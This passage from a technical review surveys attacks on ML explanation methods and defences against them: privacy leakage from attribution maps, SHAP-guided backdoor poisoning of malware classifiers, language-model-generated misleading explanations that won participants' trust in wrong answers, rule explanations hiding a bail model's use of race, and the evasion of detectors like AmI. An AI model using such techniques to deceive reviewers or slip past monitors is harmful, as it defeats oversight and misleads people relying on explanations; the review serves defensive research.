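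Gradient-times-input maps leaked the most, followed by Grad-CAM, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The Grad-CAM maps in these experiments had only 16 by 16 cells, so even a blurry map can reveal private data. Giving the attacker Grad-CAM maps for all the classes raised the factor from 33 to 39. Showing a dermatologist the maps for both "melanoma" and "mole" might help her notice an attack, but it would also put more information about the patient into the report.

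Similar attacks work on tables of personal data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo and colleagues reconstructed customers' private features from SHAP-style explanations produced with tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits made-up customer records to learn how features affect explanations, then uses that knowledge to infer a real customer's features from a stolen report. The features that most influenced the model's output were the easiest to recover.

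Stored explanations are therefore personal data, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend access controls and limits on how long they are kept. The skin clinic's reports show the overlay on a copy of the photograph, so anyone who steals a report gets the photograph without having to reconstruct it. The reconstruction attack matters more where a system stores or shares maps without the original images because someone assumes the maps are harmless.

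### Attackers can make their own explanations

Switching off the explainer doesn't remove all of these risks. Anyone who can query the model can run LIME on it, and an attacker able to train a surrogate model can explain that instead. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict the missing explanation map from the system's prediction. Using the predicted map made identification up to 2.15 times as successful as using the prediction alone.

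Attackers can also use explanations to decide which features to manipulate. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied security companies that train on files from public platforms. An attacker can submit files to these platforms but can't choose their labels, which antivirus programs assign. The attacker therefore submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

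Choosing a trigger from 2,351 features is difficult. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to measure each feature's contribution to the classifier's decisions across the whole dataset and picked the features with the largest totals, regardless of direction. For these features, they chose values that were common in the data but gave the classifier little evidence either way. When 1% of the 600,000 training files contained an eight-feature trigger, a tree-based classifier caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files it would otherwise have detected. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average.

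An attacker can't change most of these features without breaking the program. Severi and colleagues found 17 that their tool could safely alter in Windows files. By changing only those 17, and computing SHAP values purely by querying the model, they still reduced detection to about 45%. The attack didn't require the company to publish any explanations.

### Can an explanation be both useful and private?

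Shokri and colleagues found that attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, did no better than guessing. The LIME test was small, and in the same setting even the attack on plain gradients failed on the shopping data. The researchers suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad protect privacy because these methods query the model on unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness to hide bias. A faithful explanation ought to reflect any patient record that the model has memorised, so some of the privacy may come from explanations that describe the model inaccurately.

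Smoothing also protects against only some attacks. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps were nearly as useful for copying a model as raw gradients. Averaging gradients over noisy versions of an input may blur the signs that the model memorised a particular record, while preserving the general behaviour that a copied model has to learn.

Differentially private training adds noise to guarantee that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small failure probability. Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, not the size of a perturbation. An attacker who mistakes 0.1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about $e^\varepsilon \times 0.1\%$ of members. That limit is 0.7% for $\varepsilon = 2$, but for $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is almost 3,000, which puts the limit above 100%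 and makes it meaningless. The guarantee also covers explanations computed only from the trained model.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 8 and found that their attacks did little or no better than guessing, while the models stayed accurate. They didn't test whether the explanations were still useful. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that such training can substantially damage both the predictions and the explanations. Huang and colleagues may have seen less damage to predictions because they started from large pretrained models. The guarantee covers only training records, so it doesn't protect a new patient's photograph from reconstruction or stop a competitor from copying the model.

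Changing the explanations themselves can reduce privacy leaks with little loss of usefulness. Oksuz and colleagues report in *DeepLeak* (2026) that clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. In another study, however, slightly perturbing the explanation maps did little to prevent model copying, changing the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

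The right compromise depends on who receives the explanation. A hospital can show overlays to its own dermatologists without letting outsiders submit thousands of images. A lender that explains every refusal must do so for any applicant it turns down, and an attacker can spread applications over many accounts.

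## Do explanations help people or software notice an attack?

An explanation can expose an attack only if it looks different when the label is wrong and a person or program reacts to the difference. Joint attacks such as ADV² remove much of this difference from attribution maps. Two experiments tested how people react to misleading explanations, but they used written reasons and rules instead of maps. Other researchers have used software to detect attacks, which can compare each explanation with thousands of normal ones.

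### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI system's answers to multiple-choice questions, each with a short written explanation. The participants came from an American university and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on. Each participant saw 40 questions in random order. The system gave right answers with valid explanations for 10 of them, and wrong answers with misleading explanations for the other 30.

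The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations. The researchers prompted it to defend a given answer, varying the form of reasoning, the type of evidence, the tone and the use of visual emphasis. An explanation defending a bad investment, for example, might refer to a finance journal or compare the fund to a basket of varied goods. Smaller language models then checked that each explanation followed the instructions and rated how trustworthy it seemed. The researchers discarded the lowest-rated explanations, and a real attacker could filter them in the same way.

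The table shows the average trust ratings.

| Ratings included | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, valid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
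| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row. When people relied on the explanation, which they did about 65% of the time, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. But participants saw the answer before reporting what they had relied on. Someone who recognised an error would probably have reported relying on prior knowledge, so the first row leaves out many people who noticed something wrong. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. That is still a weak warning, but it is the more relevant figure for a hospital, which can't choose when its doctors rely on explanations.

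Participants were best at recognising errors on easy questions. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more than right ones, and the gap was larger in medicine and business. These results fit Vadillo and colleagues' view that a forged explanation has to be more convincing for a more expert reader. Fan and colleagues did not recruit doctors, who might have rejected many of the wrong medical answers.

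The most persuasive explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations, while flattery and emotional appeals were usually less persuasive. With the best combination, participants rated wrong answers 0.91 points above right ones. The 205 participants gave about 8,200 ratings across 126 possible combinations, or roughly 65 per combination, so some combinations may have ranked near the top by chance.

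Trust also fell slightly during the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5. Participants' next rating averaged 4.1 after one low rating and about 2.0 after ten in a row. Fan and colleagues interpret this as participants losing trust as they detect more attacks. The lower average may also arise because people who distrust nearly every answer are the most likely to give ten low ratings in a row.

The experiment had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made people trust wrong answers more. It therefore gives no estimate of the acceptance rate without a map, $a_0$ in the earlier inequality. Participants also reported their trust without having to act on the answers.

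### Explanations that hide a model's use of race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could persuade people to approve a model they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to using race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

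The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. The model was a list of if-then rules, so the students could read it directly. One group saw the model, and three others each saw a different explanation of it, also written as rules. The researchers asked all 41 participants in this stage whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

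| What the group saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | shown | absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | absent | absent | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | shown | shown | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | absent | shown | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is much too large for that. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

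All three explanations matched the model's decisions in 97% to 99% of cases. This is possible because other facts can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme example in which a permitted feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$ always have the same value. If the model approves people when $x_2 \ge 0$ and the explanation gives the rule as $x_1 \ge 0$, the explanation predicts every decision correctly. Comparing an explanation's predictions with the real decisions could expose the rigged COMPAS model described earlier but would not expose this deception.

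Explanations can also help. The students who saw Explanation 2 learned that the model used race and gender, and 90% of them rejected the model, almost the same share as among those who saw the model itself. The explanation gave them a fact they could judge without understanding how the model worked.

### From words and rules to attribution maps

These results apply only partly to attribution maps. An attacker has fewer ways to persuade the dermatologist with a map, which can't include an invented citation or text in an expert's tone. But a map also gives her less to check, because a highlight on the lesion is consistent with either diagnosis. In a written explanation, a law student can object to a rule about race, and someone who knows history can spot a false statement about a war.

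In the virtual mushroom hunt mentioned earlier, Grad-CAM maps helped, but there was no attacker. Fan and colleagues, and Lakkaraju and Bastani, studied deception but did not alter any inputs. None of the three experiments measured how often a doctor would accept a wrong label when a joint attack had also produced a convincing map.

Research on explanations in computer security also often does not specify who will read them. Nadeem and colleagues, who selected 75 studies after reviewing more than 300 papers, found several that did not distinguish between a model's developers and its users. A developer can compare maps for thousands of photographs to look for patterns, while the dermatologist sees one map at a time. A map that helps the developer find a fault may therefore be of little use to the dermatologist.

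### Software that looks for unusual explanations

Software can compare a new explanation with thousands of others and measure differences too small for a person to see. Fong and Vedaldi's early detector worked this way, recognising adversarial images from their MASK maps. Later detectors use other explainers and sometimes examine the network's inner layers instead of the pixels.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP to measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributed to each class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so every photograph had a signature of 640 numbers. One altered photograph of a car, which the classifier labelled "cat", had a signature with some features typical of cars and others typical of cats. The researchers trained a second network on the signatures of about 19,500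 clean and 10,100 altered photographs to tell the two kinds apart.

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered image than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. When the test used types of attack that were not in the training data, the AUC was 0.965 and 0.973, respectively, so the detector had learned more than the marks of the particular attacks it was trained on.

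*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes a test for adversarial inputs that needs no examples of attacks. The defender masks a few of the features with the highest attributions, such as the most important pixels in a photograph of a mole, and runs the classifier again to see whether the label changes. The label tended to change for adversarial inputs but not for natural ones.

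Some differences between the explanations of normal and attacked inputs are of little practical use because seeing them requires the true label. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) deals with classifiers that identify how a radio signal carries its data. As a PGD attack grew stronger, the signal's SHAP values fell and more of them became negative. But the researchers calculated these values for signals whose true labels they knew. They note that this isn't practical for incoming signals, whose labels are uncertain.

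Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, avoid the need for both labels and examples of attacks. Their detector adds random noise to an input $x$ to get $x'$ and measures two changes:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x)\rVert, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert g(x'; f) - g(x; f)\rVert.$$

Here $Z$ stands for the classifier's raw class scores and $g$ for the integrated-gradients map. The defender calculates both numbers for clean images, uses them to set thresholds and rejects inputs on the wrong side. With detailed photographs, noise tends to affect clean images more than adversarial ones, so too small an effect is suspicious. Bhusal and colleagues expect the opposite with simple images such as handwritten digits.

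The table shows the AUC for four attacks. In the first three, no pixel could change by more than 8 brightness steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one step | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| PGD: many steps from a random starting point | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| BIM: many steps from the clean image | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CW: a separate optimisation method | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

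PGD and BIM are almost the same attack. According to Bhusal and colleagues, the main difference is that PGD starts from a random point near the photograph, while BIM starts from the photograph itself. Yet on ResNet, the detector was nearly perfect against PGD and worse than guessing against BIM. With a budget of 64 brightness steps, its AUC against BIM rose only to 0.62. An attacker could therefore evade this detector by choosing a different starting point, without knowing that the detector existed. The PGD formula given at the start also begins from the clean image, so it is BIM in their terminology.

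A high AUC may also not be enough when attacks are rare. In one of the detector's better results, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, it caught 82.2% of CW images with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean ones. If a clinic received 10,000 photographs and an attacker had altered ten of them, a detector with those rates would catch about eight of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. About 12 of every 13 alarms would be false, and a doctor who learned this might begin to ignore them.

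### The rise and fall of a face-recognition detector

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI for face-recognition networks. It uses interpretability but doesn't compare attribution maps. They reasoned that a network should recognise a person by features such as the eyes and nose. An adversarial photograph leaves these features almost unchanged, so something else must cause the network's wrong answer.

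The defender first has to find the neurons that respond to each facial feature. For the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons stayed the same. They called the neurons on both lists witnesses for the nose. Their detector, AmI, strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons in a copy of the network. If the copy and the original network classify the photograph as different people, AmI rejects it.

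AmI detected 94% of adversarial photographs on average across seven types of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary ones. A leading alternative, an input-simplifying filter like those mentioned earlier, detected 55% and wrongly rejected 23.3%.

A few months later, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that AmI is not robust. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and altered a photograph until the original network was highly confident in that identity. He ignored AmI while making the image, then checked whether AmI detected it. If it did, he tried again. The median photograph took 25 attempts, but every photograph eventually passed, so AmI detected 0% of the final images.

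The figures of 94% and 0% conflict less than they appear to, because Tao and colleagues measured how often a single adversarial image passes, while Carlini measured whether an attacker can find one that does. If every attempt has the same chance of passing and half of all photographs pass within 25 attempts, that chance is about 2.7%, so AmI would reject about 97% of individual attempts and still fail against an attacker who kept trying.

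Carlini's attacker needs to know which images AmI accepts, but doesn't need to understand AmI. Anyone with a copy of the system can test images privately, and Tao and colleagues had published their code. An attacker who could test images only on an airport's scanner would leave a record of rejected attempts. Carlini expected that an attack designed specifically for AmI would be much more efficient.

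Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later found that the original results depended on a setting called $\beta$. AmI strengthens a witness neuron with value $v$ according to

$$v' = \Big(1.15 + 1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)\,v,$$

where $\min$ is the lowest value and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta = 60$ raises the value by about 20%, while $\beta = 5$ raises it by about 60%. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the copy differ more from the original network, and the two are more likely to disagree.

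Tao and colleagues reported detecting 85% to 98% of adversarial photographs in six tests. When Ma and Ye repeated those tests with the default setting, they detected between 19% and 66%. They could match the published figures only by choosing $\beta$ separately for each kind of attack, using values from 8 to 19. A defender can't do this because she doesn't know which attack is coming. Detection also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network, although those comparisons involved only a few images.

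Ma and Ye then ran Carlini's code and found that setting $\beta = 5$ caught all three images that had escaped the default setting. They present this as a detection rate of 100%. By their counts, 1,320 of 6,705 altered photographs fooled the original network, and AmI flagged all of them. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the other 5,385, in which the network still recognised the person. Those were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so the rate of false alarms on clean ones might be lower. If it were close to 92%, an airport using AmI would stop nearly everyone.

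### Attackers who plan for the detector

AmI was not the first detector to fail this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had examined ten detection methods and evaded every one with attacks designed for it. An attacker who has the detector can add it to the loss, much as ADV² adds the explainer:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{det}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \varepsilon.$$

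The new term $\ell_{\mathrm{det}}$ is large when the detector gives the image a high suspicion score. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images do not inherently differ from natural ones in the ways researchers had believed. If a detector relies on a by-product of ordinary attacks, an attacker can search for images that lack that by-product.

Fidel and colleagues left such attacks on their SHAP signatures to future work. They point out that adapting an attack would not be trivial because their computation of SHAP values is not differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow its gradient. But this offers limited protection. Their signature describes only how the 64 neurons in the second-to-last layer contribute to the classes. In the simplest case, where SHAP explains the raw class scores and treats the neurons as independent, neuron $k$'s contribution to class $c$ is

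$$\phi_{k,c} = w_{k,c}\,(a_k - \bar a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the neuron's value, $\bar a_k$ its average over reference images and $w_{k,c}$ its weight. The 640 numbers then follow directly from 64 neuron values. An attacker who made a car's neuron values match those of a clean cat photograph would also reproduce the cat's signature, without ever differentiating SHAP. Whether this is possible within a small perturbation budget needs testing. Carlini's method of trying repeatedly doesn't require the detector's gradient either.

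The masking test has a similar weakness, which its developers acknowledge. They argue that an attacker would face an extra obstacle, having to make the attributions resemble those of the original input as well as fool the classifier. ADV² does both for the four explainers it targets, although its images might still fail the masking test because hiding the most important pixels could change the label. Explanation-preserving backdoors have already defeated defences that use explanations to look for a trigger.

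Whether a detector catches an attack can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) tested a detector against two informed attackers. The first knew the detection strategy but did not have the detector, and searched for misclassified images whose internal representation stayed close to that of the real image. The detector still performed well against this attacker. The second had the detector itself and could evade it with the CW attack, but not with the one-step FGSM. A hospital might therefore gain some protection by keeping its detector secret, but it would lose that protection if an insider leaked the detector.

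Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against an attacker who tried to control the changes in both the scores and the map. In one test, the AUC fell to 0.69. They still consider the detector competitive and note that the attack requires more computation. This AUC is better than guessing, but nearly a third of the time the detector would rate a randomly chosen altered image as less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

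### When does an explanation add information?

An explanation adds information about a possible error if it tends to look different when the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of a clinic's labels are wrong because of ordinary mistakes. The map looks convincing for 90% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Among photographs with convincing maps, the share of wrong labels is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%.$$

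Among cases with odd maps, it is 24%, so the dermatologist can check those more carefully and spend less time on cases with convincing maps.

Now suppose that all the wrong labels come from joint attacks and have convincing maps. The 0.4 in the formula becomes 1, and the share of wrong labels among the convincing cases rises to 5.5%, slightly more than the 5% she would expect without any map. A convincing map should therefore no longer make her more confident in the label.

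In practice, the dermatologist doesn't know what caused an error. If joint attacks caused a tenth of the wrong labels and the rest were ordinary mistakes, 2.6% of the labels with convincing maps would be wrong. The maps would still help her overall, but she couldn't use them to detect the attacks. So a clinic could find that its maps reduce ordinary mistakes without learning anything about its security.

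A reviewer can more easily notice a problem when an explanation gives her something she can check for herself. Fan and colleagues' participants recognised more errors when they relied on their own knowledge, and the law students rejected the bail model once they could see that it used race. Similarly, the dermatologist can notice a problem if a map highlights a hair or a ruler, but not if it highlights the lesion.

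Letting reviewers choose which explanations to see may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, which is close to the share among students who saw the model itself. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the method would offer little protection if the attacker also controlled the tool that answered the reviewers' questions.

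## Can explanations be made resistant to manipulation?

A radiologist who chooses a biopsy site from a highlighted scan needs the highlight to stay in place when someone slightly alters the scan, because her attacker leaves the diagnosis correct and has to move the highlight. The attacker in the skin clinic changes the diagnosis from "melanoma" to "harmless mole" and wants the highlight to stay on the lesion, so a stable explanation helps him. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that making explanations stable helps attackers who want to preserve the explanation.

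The defender could instead require the maps of two nearby inputs to differ noticeably whenever their labels differ. The dermatologist might then notice the attack, but the rule helps an attacker who wants to change both the label and the map and doesn't care what the new map looks like. The rule would also apply to unaltered photographs, so two similar lesions on opposite sides of the decision boundary would need visibly different maps even if the classifier relied on the same patch of skin in both.

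This dilemma exists only because the attacker can change the label. If no alteration within the perturbation budget could change the label, explanation-preserving attacks would be impossible and a stable map would have no drawback. A clinic therefore needs both a classifier with stable labels and an explainer with stable maps, but most defences provide only stable maps.

### What is a robust explanation?

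Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs and $D$ the distance between two maps, after rescaling both maps to the same range. The simplest definition requires that for every altered input $\tilde x$,

$$d(x, \tilde x) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; D\big(g(x; f),\, g(\tilde x; f)\big) \le \rho .$$

Any change to the input within the budget $\varepsilon$ may then move the map by at most $\rho$. A weaker definition requires this only when the original and changed inputs get the same label, because a new label changes the question being explained, for example from "why is this a dog?" to "why is this a cat?"

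| Requirement for nearby inputs | Attacks it counters | Attacks it doesn't counter |
|---|---|---|
| Similar maps if the labels match | Prediction-preserving | Dual, explanation-preserving |
| Similar maps whatever the labels | Prediction-preserving, dual | Explanation-preserving (helps them) |
| Different maps if the labels differ | Explanation-preserving | Untargeted dual (helps them) |

Noppel and Wressnegger write that all their stability definitions help attackers who want to change a prediction while preserving its explanation. The same-label definition helps only indirectly, because it places no limit on the explanation once the label changes. But a method that keeps explanations stable within a class will often keep them stable across the class boundary too.

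A stricter version, Lipschitz continuity, requires $D \le K\, d(x, \tilde x)$ for a fixed number $K$, so that smaller changes to the input allow only smaller changes to the map. With $K = 2$, changing the input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.03$ can change the map by at most 0.06. An explainer can meet the simpler definition without being Lipschitz continuous. For example, one that jumps between two maps 0.05 apart meets the simpler definition with $\rho = 0.06$, but the jump stays the same size however close the two inputs are.

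Requiring too much stability makes an explanation useless. If nearby inputs must always have identical maps, then all photographs must have the same map, because any photograph can be turned into any other in small steps and the map cannot change at any step.

A hospital comparing products also has to check what a supplier means by "attributional robustness", because Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the term for both the Lipschitz definition and the same-label one. They also distinguish a guarantee for one input from a guarantee for all inputs. The first is much easier to get, and there may be no single useful $\varepsilon$ that works for every input.

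### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues' defence leaves the classifier unchanged and computes the explanation from a smoothed copy, in which softplus replaces every ReLU. Their curvature theorem limits how much the gradient map can change direction, and the limit tightens as the softplus parameter $\beta$ decreases.

In the earlier example $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, moving from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$ switched the gradient map from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The slope of softplus is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and here $z = a - b$ is 0.01 before the attack and −0.01 after it. With $\beta = 10$, the map is $(0.525, 0.475)$ before and $(0.475, 0.525)$ after, so the attack barely changes it. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the softened copy is nearly identical to the original and the map switches as before.

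SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, does something similar. For a single ReLU, the two methods can agree exactly. The ReLU's slope is 1 if its noisy input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, this probability is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, the slope of softplus. The main practical difference is computing time, since the softened copy needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy. Averaging 50 copies therefore takes about 50 times as long.

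Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps of attacked images by smoothing the explanations with softplus, and Noppel and Wressnegger also report that smoothed explanations are less vulnerable. But a white-box attacker can include the smoothed explainer in the attack's loss function, and softplus makes the attacker's calculation easier because its second derivatives aren't zero. Smoothing protects the map only by reducing how far it can move.

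Smoothing also makes the map less exact at the input itself. At $(0.60, 0.50)$ with $\beta = 10$, the map is $(0.73, 0.27)$, although $b$ has no effect on the output until it rises by 0.1. Smoothing doesn't change the skin clinic's classifier, so every photograph that fooled it still does.

### Training a classifier with less curvature

A designer can also reduce the curvature of the classifier itself. On the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde x$, the gradient changes at a rate set by the Hessian $H$, so

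$$\lVert \nabla f(\tilde x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert \int_0^1 \lVert H(x + t(\tilde x - x)) \rVert_F \, dt ,$$

where $\lVert H \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding a penalty on $H$ to the training loss should therefore make gradient maps more stable. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, however, the Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries, so designers use cheaper substitutes.

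Of the methods for limiting the Hessian, weight decay takes the least computation. It penalises large weights, which limits the Hessian indirectly. Smooth surface regularisation penalises only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the direction where the function bends most. The raw scores of a ReLU network have no curvature inside each linear region, so a penalty on their second derivatives would miss the sharp edges between regions. For these networks, the designer has to use smooth activation functions instead or penalise the curvature of the loss.

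Explanation-based optimisation (ExpO) has two versions. One avoids second derivatives by sampling inputs near each training example and penalising the classifier if a linear function fits its outputs there badly. The other penalises differences between the maps of neighbouring inputs. Both average over neighbours, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. In Ghorbani and colleagues' simple model, random changes to every colour value of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph typically move the score only 1/388 as far as an attack of the same size, so a classifier can look stable on random neighbours and still be easy to attack.

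Penalties can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, tested a related penalty on the size of the gradient. On one collection of photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from 39% to 72%. On pictures from one wildlife camera, it cut accuracy on unaltered images from 79% to 46%, and accuracy under attack stayed below 4%. This penalty restricts slope instead of curvature. A steep straight line has a large but constant gradient, so penalising slope may reduce accuracy without being the most direct way to stabilise the explanation map.

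### Projecting the map onto realistic directions

Anders and colleagues discovered model manipulations that hide discrimination by changing how the model treats unrealistic inputs. To counter them, they remove the part of the gradient that points towards such inputs.

Their bank example shows why this works. Real applicants pay 40% of their income in tax, so a realistic record can change in only two ways. Gender can change, or income can rise by 1 while taxes rise by 0.4. The manipulated model has the gradient $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ for gender, income and taxes. Along the income direction $(0, 1, 0.4)$, the two large numbers cancel, since $400.1 - 0.4 \times 1000 = 0.1$. Dividing by the squared length of that direction, 1.16, and multiplying by the direction gives the income part of the projected map. The result is

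$$(0.9,\; 0.086,\; 0.034),$$

and gender again looks by far the most important. The honest model's gradient, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, has exactly the same projection. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the projection depends only on the data, so an attacker who controls the model can't influence it.

The auditor needs representative data of her own to estimate the realistic directions. This is simple for a tax rule but much harder for photographs, because nobody can write down what makes an image realistic. Including too many directions leaves some of the manipulation in the map, while including too few removes real evidence from it.

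Projection can also hide an attack on the input. Suppose a woman with an income of 1 reports taxes of 0.399 instead of 0.4. The manipulated model multiplies the difference by −1,000, which raises her score from −0.8 to 0.2, and she gets the loan. The projected map still shows gender as the main reason, because the tiny change in taxes that caused the decision lies almost entirely in the direction that projection removes. Adversarial photographs may work in a similar way, since their noise usually doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph. Projection could then protect a hospital from a supplier who manipulates the model, but hide the evidence that a patient has manipulated the input.

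### Using several explainers

ADV² images transfer poorly between explainers, so a hospital can benefit from using several explainers at once. Noppel and Wressnegger report that averages of several explainers' maps are more robust than single maps for this reason, though attacks transfer to some extent between explainers of the same family.

Averaging the maps from several explainers reduces the effect of forging one of them. If a prediction-preserving attack changes one of four maps by 0.4 per pixel and leaves the other three alone, the average changes by at most 0.1. Using several explainers can also help against an explanation-preserving attack, even if none of the maps is made stable, because the maps that the attacker ignored may still look odd.

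An attacker who knows about all $k$ explainers can target all of them:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \lVert g_j(x; f) - m_j \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \varepsilon .$$

Noppel's team fooled three explainers at once with a manipulated model. How much harder this is to do by altering a single photograph depends on how the hospital presents the maps. If it shows only their average, the attacker has to control just one map, and errors in the individual maps can cancel. For example, if one map is 0.2 too bright at the edge of the lesion and another is 0.2 too dark, their average matches the attacker's target. If the hospital shows the maps side by side, the attacker has to get every one right.

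CAM produces a blurry region and gradient saliency produces scattered dots, so a reviewer will see differences between the maps even for clean photographs. The hospital would have to learn how much the maps normally differ before it could treat a difference as a warning.

### Training the explainer on attacked inputs

Some explainers are themselves trained networks, so a designer can train them to react to attacks. Zhang and colleagues proposed this for RTS and called it adversarial interpretation distillation. During training, they run ADV² on each photograph to get an attacked version $A(x)$, and add the term

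$$\ell_{\mathrm{aid}} = -\lVert g(x; f) - g(A(x); f) \rVert_1$$

to the explainer's usual loss. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the two maps more different. This is the opposite of smoothing. The explainer learns to give a visibly different map when an attack has changed the label, which is what the dermatologist needs.

The method therefore takes the other side of the defender's dilemma. It doesn't protect the biopsy, and it makes the job easier for an attacker who is satisfied with any unusual map. An attacker can also run ADV² again on the retrained explainer, so the defence works only if it withstands new attacks as well as the ones it was trained on. The explanation also becomes less useful, because a map trained to change is partly an alarm, and the dermatologist can't tell which marks show what the classifier relied on.

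For black-box explainers, Lakkaraju and colleagues used adversarial training to make a simple surrogate model, like the one LIME fits, match the classifier on unusual inputs as well as typical ones. This makes it harder for a manipulated classifier to produce acceptable outputs only on the explainer's queries.

### What can be guaranteed?

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against the next one, so researchers have looked for proofs that an explanation cannot be manipulated. For a ReLU network, they can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest border of its linear region. Within that distance the gradient is constant, so no attack can change the gradient map. But the distance can be tiny. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, the point $(0.51, 0.50)$ is 0.007 from the border. The guarantee also covers only explainers that use the plain gradient.

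Randomised smoothing gives wider guarantees. The explainer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and averages their maps, with every entry scaled between 0 and 1. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, Levine and colleagues used this method to guarantee that a certain number of the $k$ most important features stay among the top $k$.

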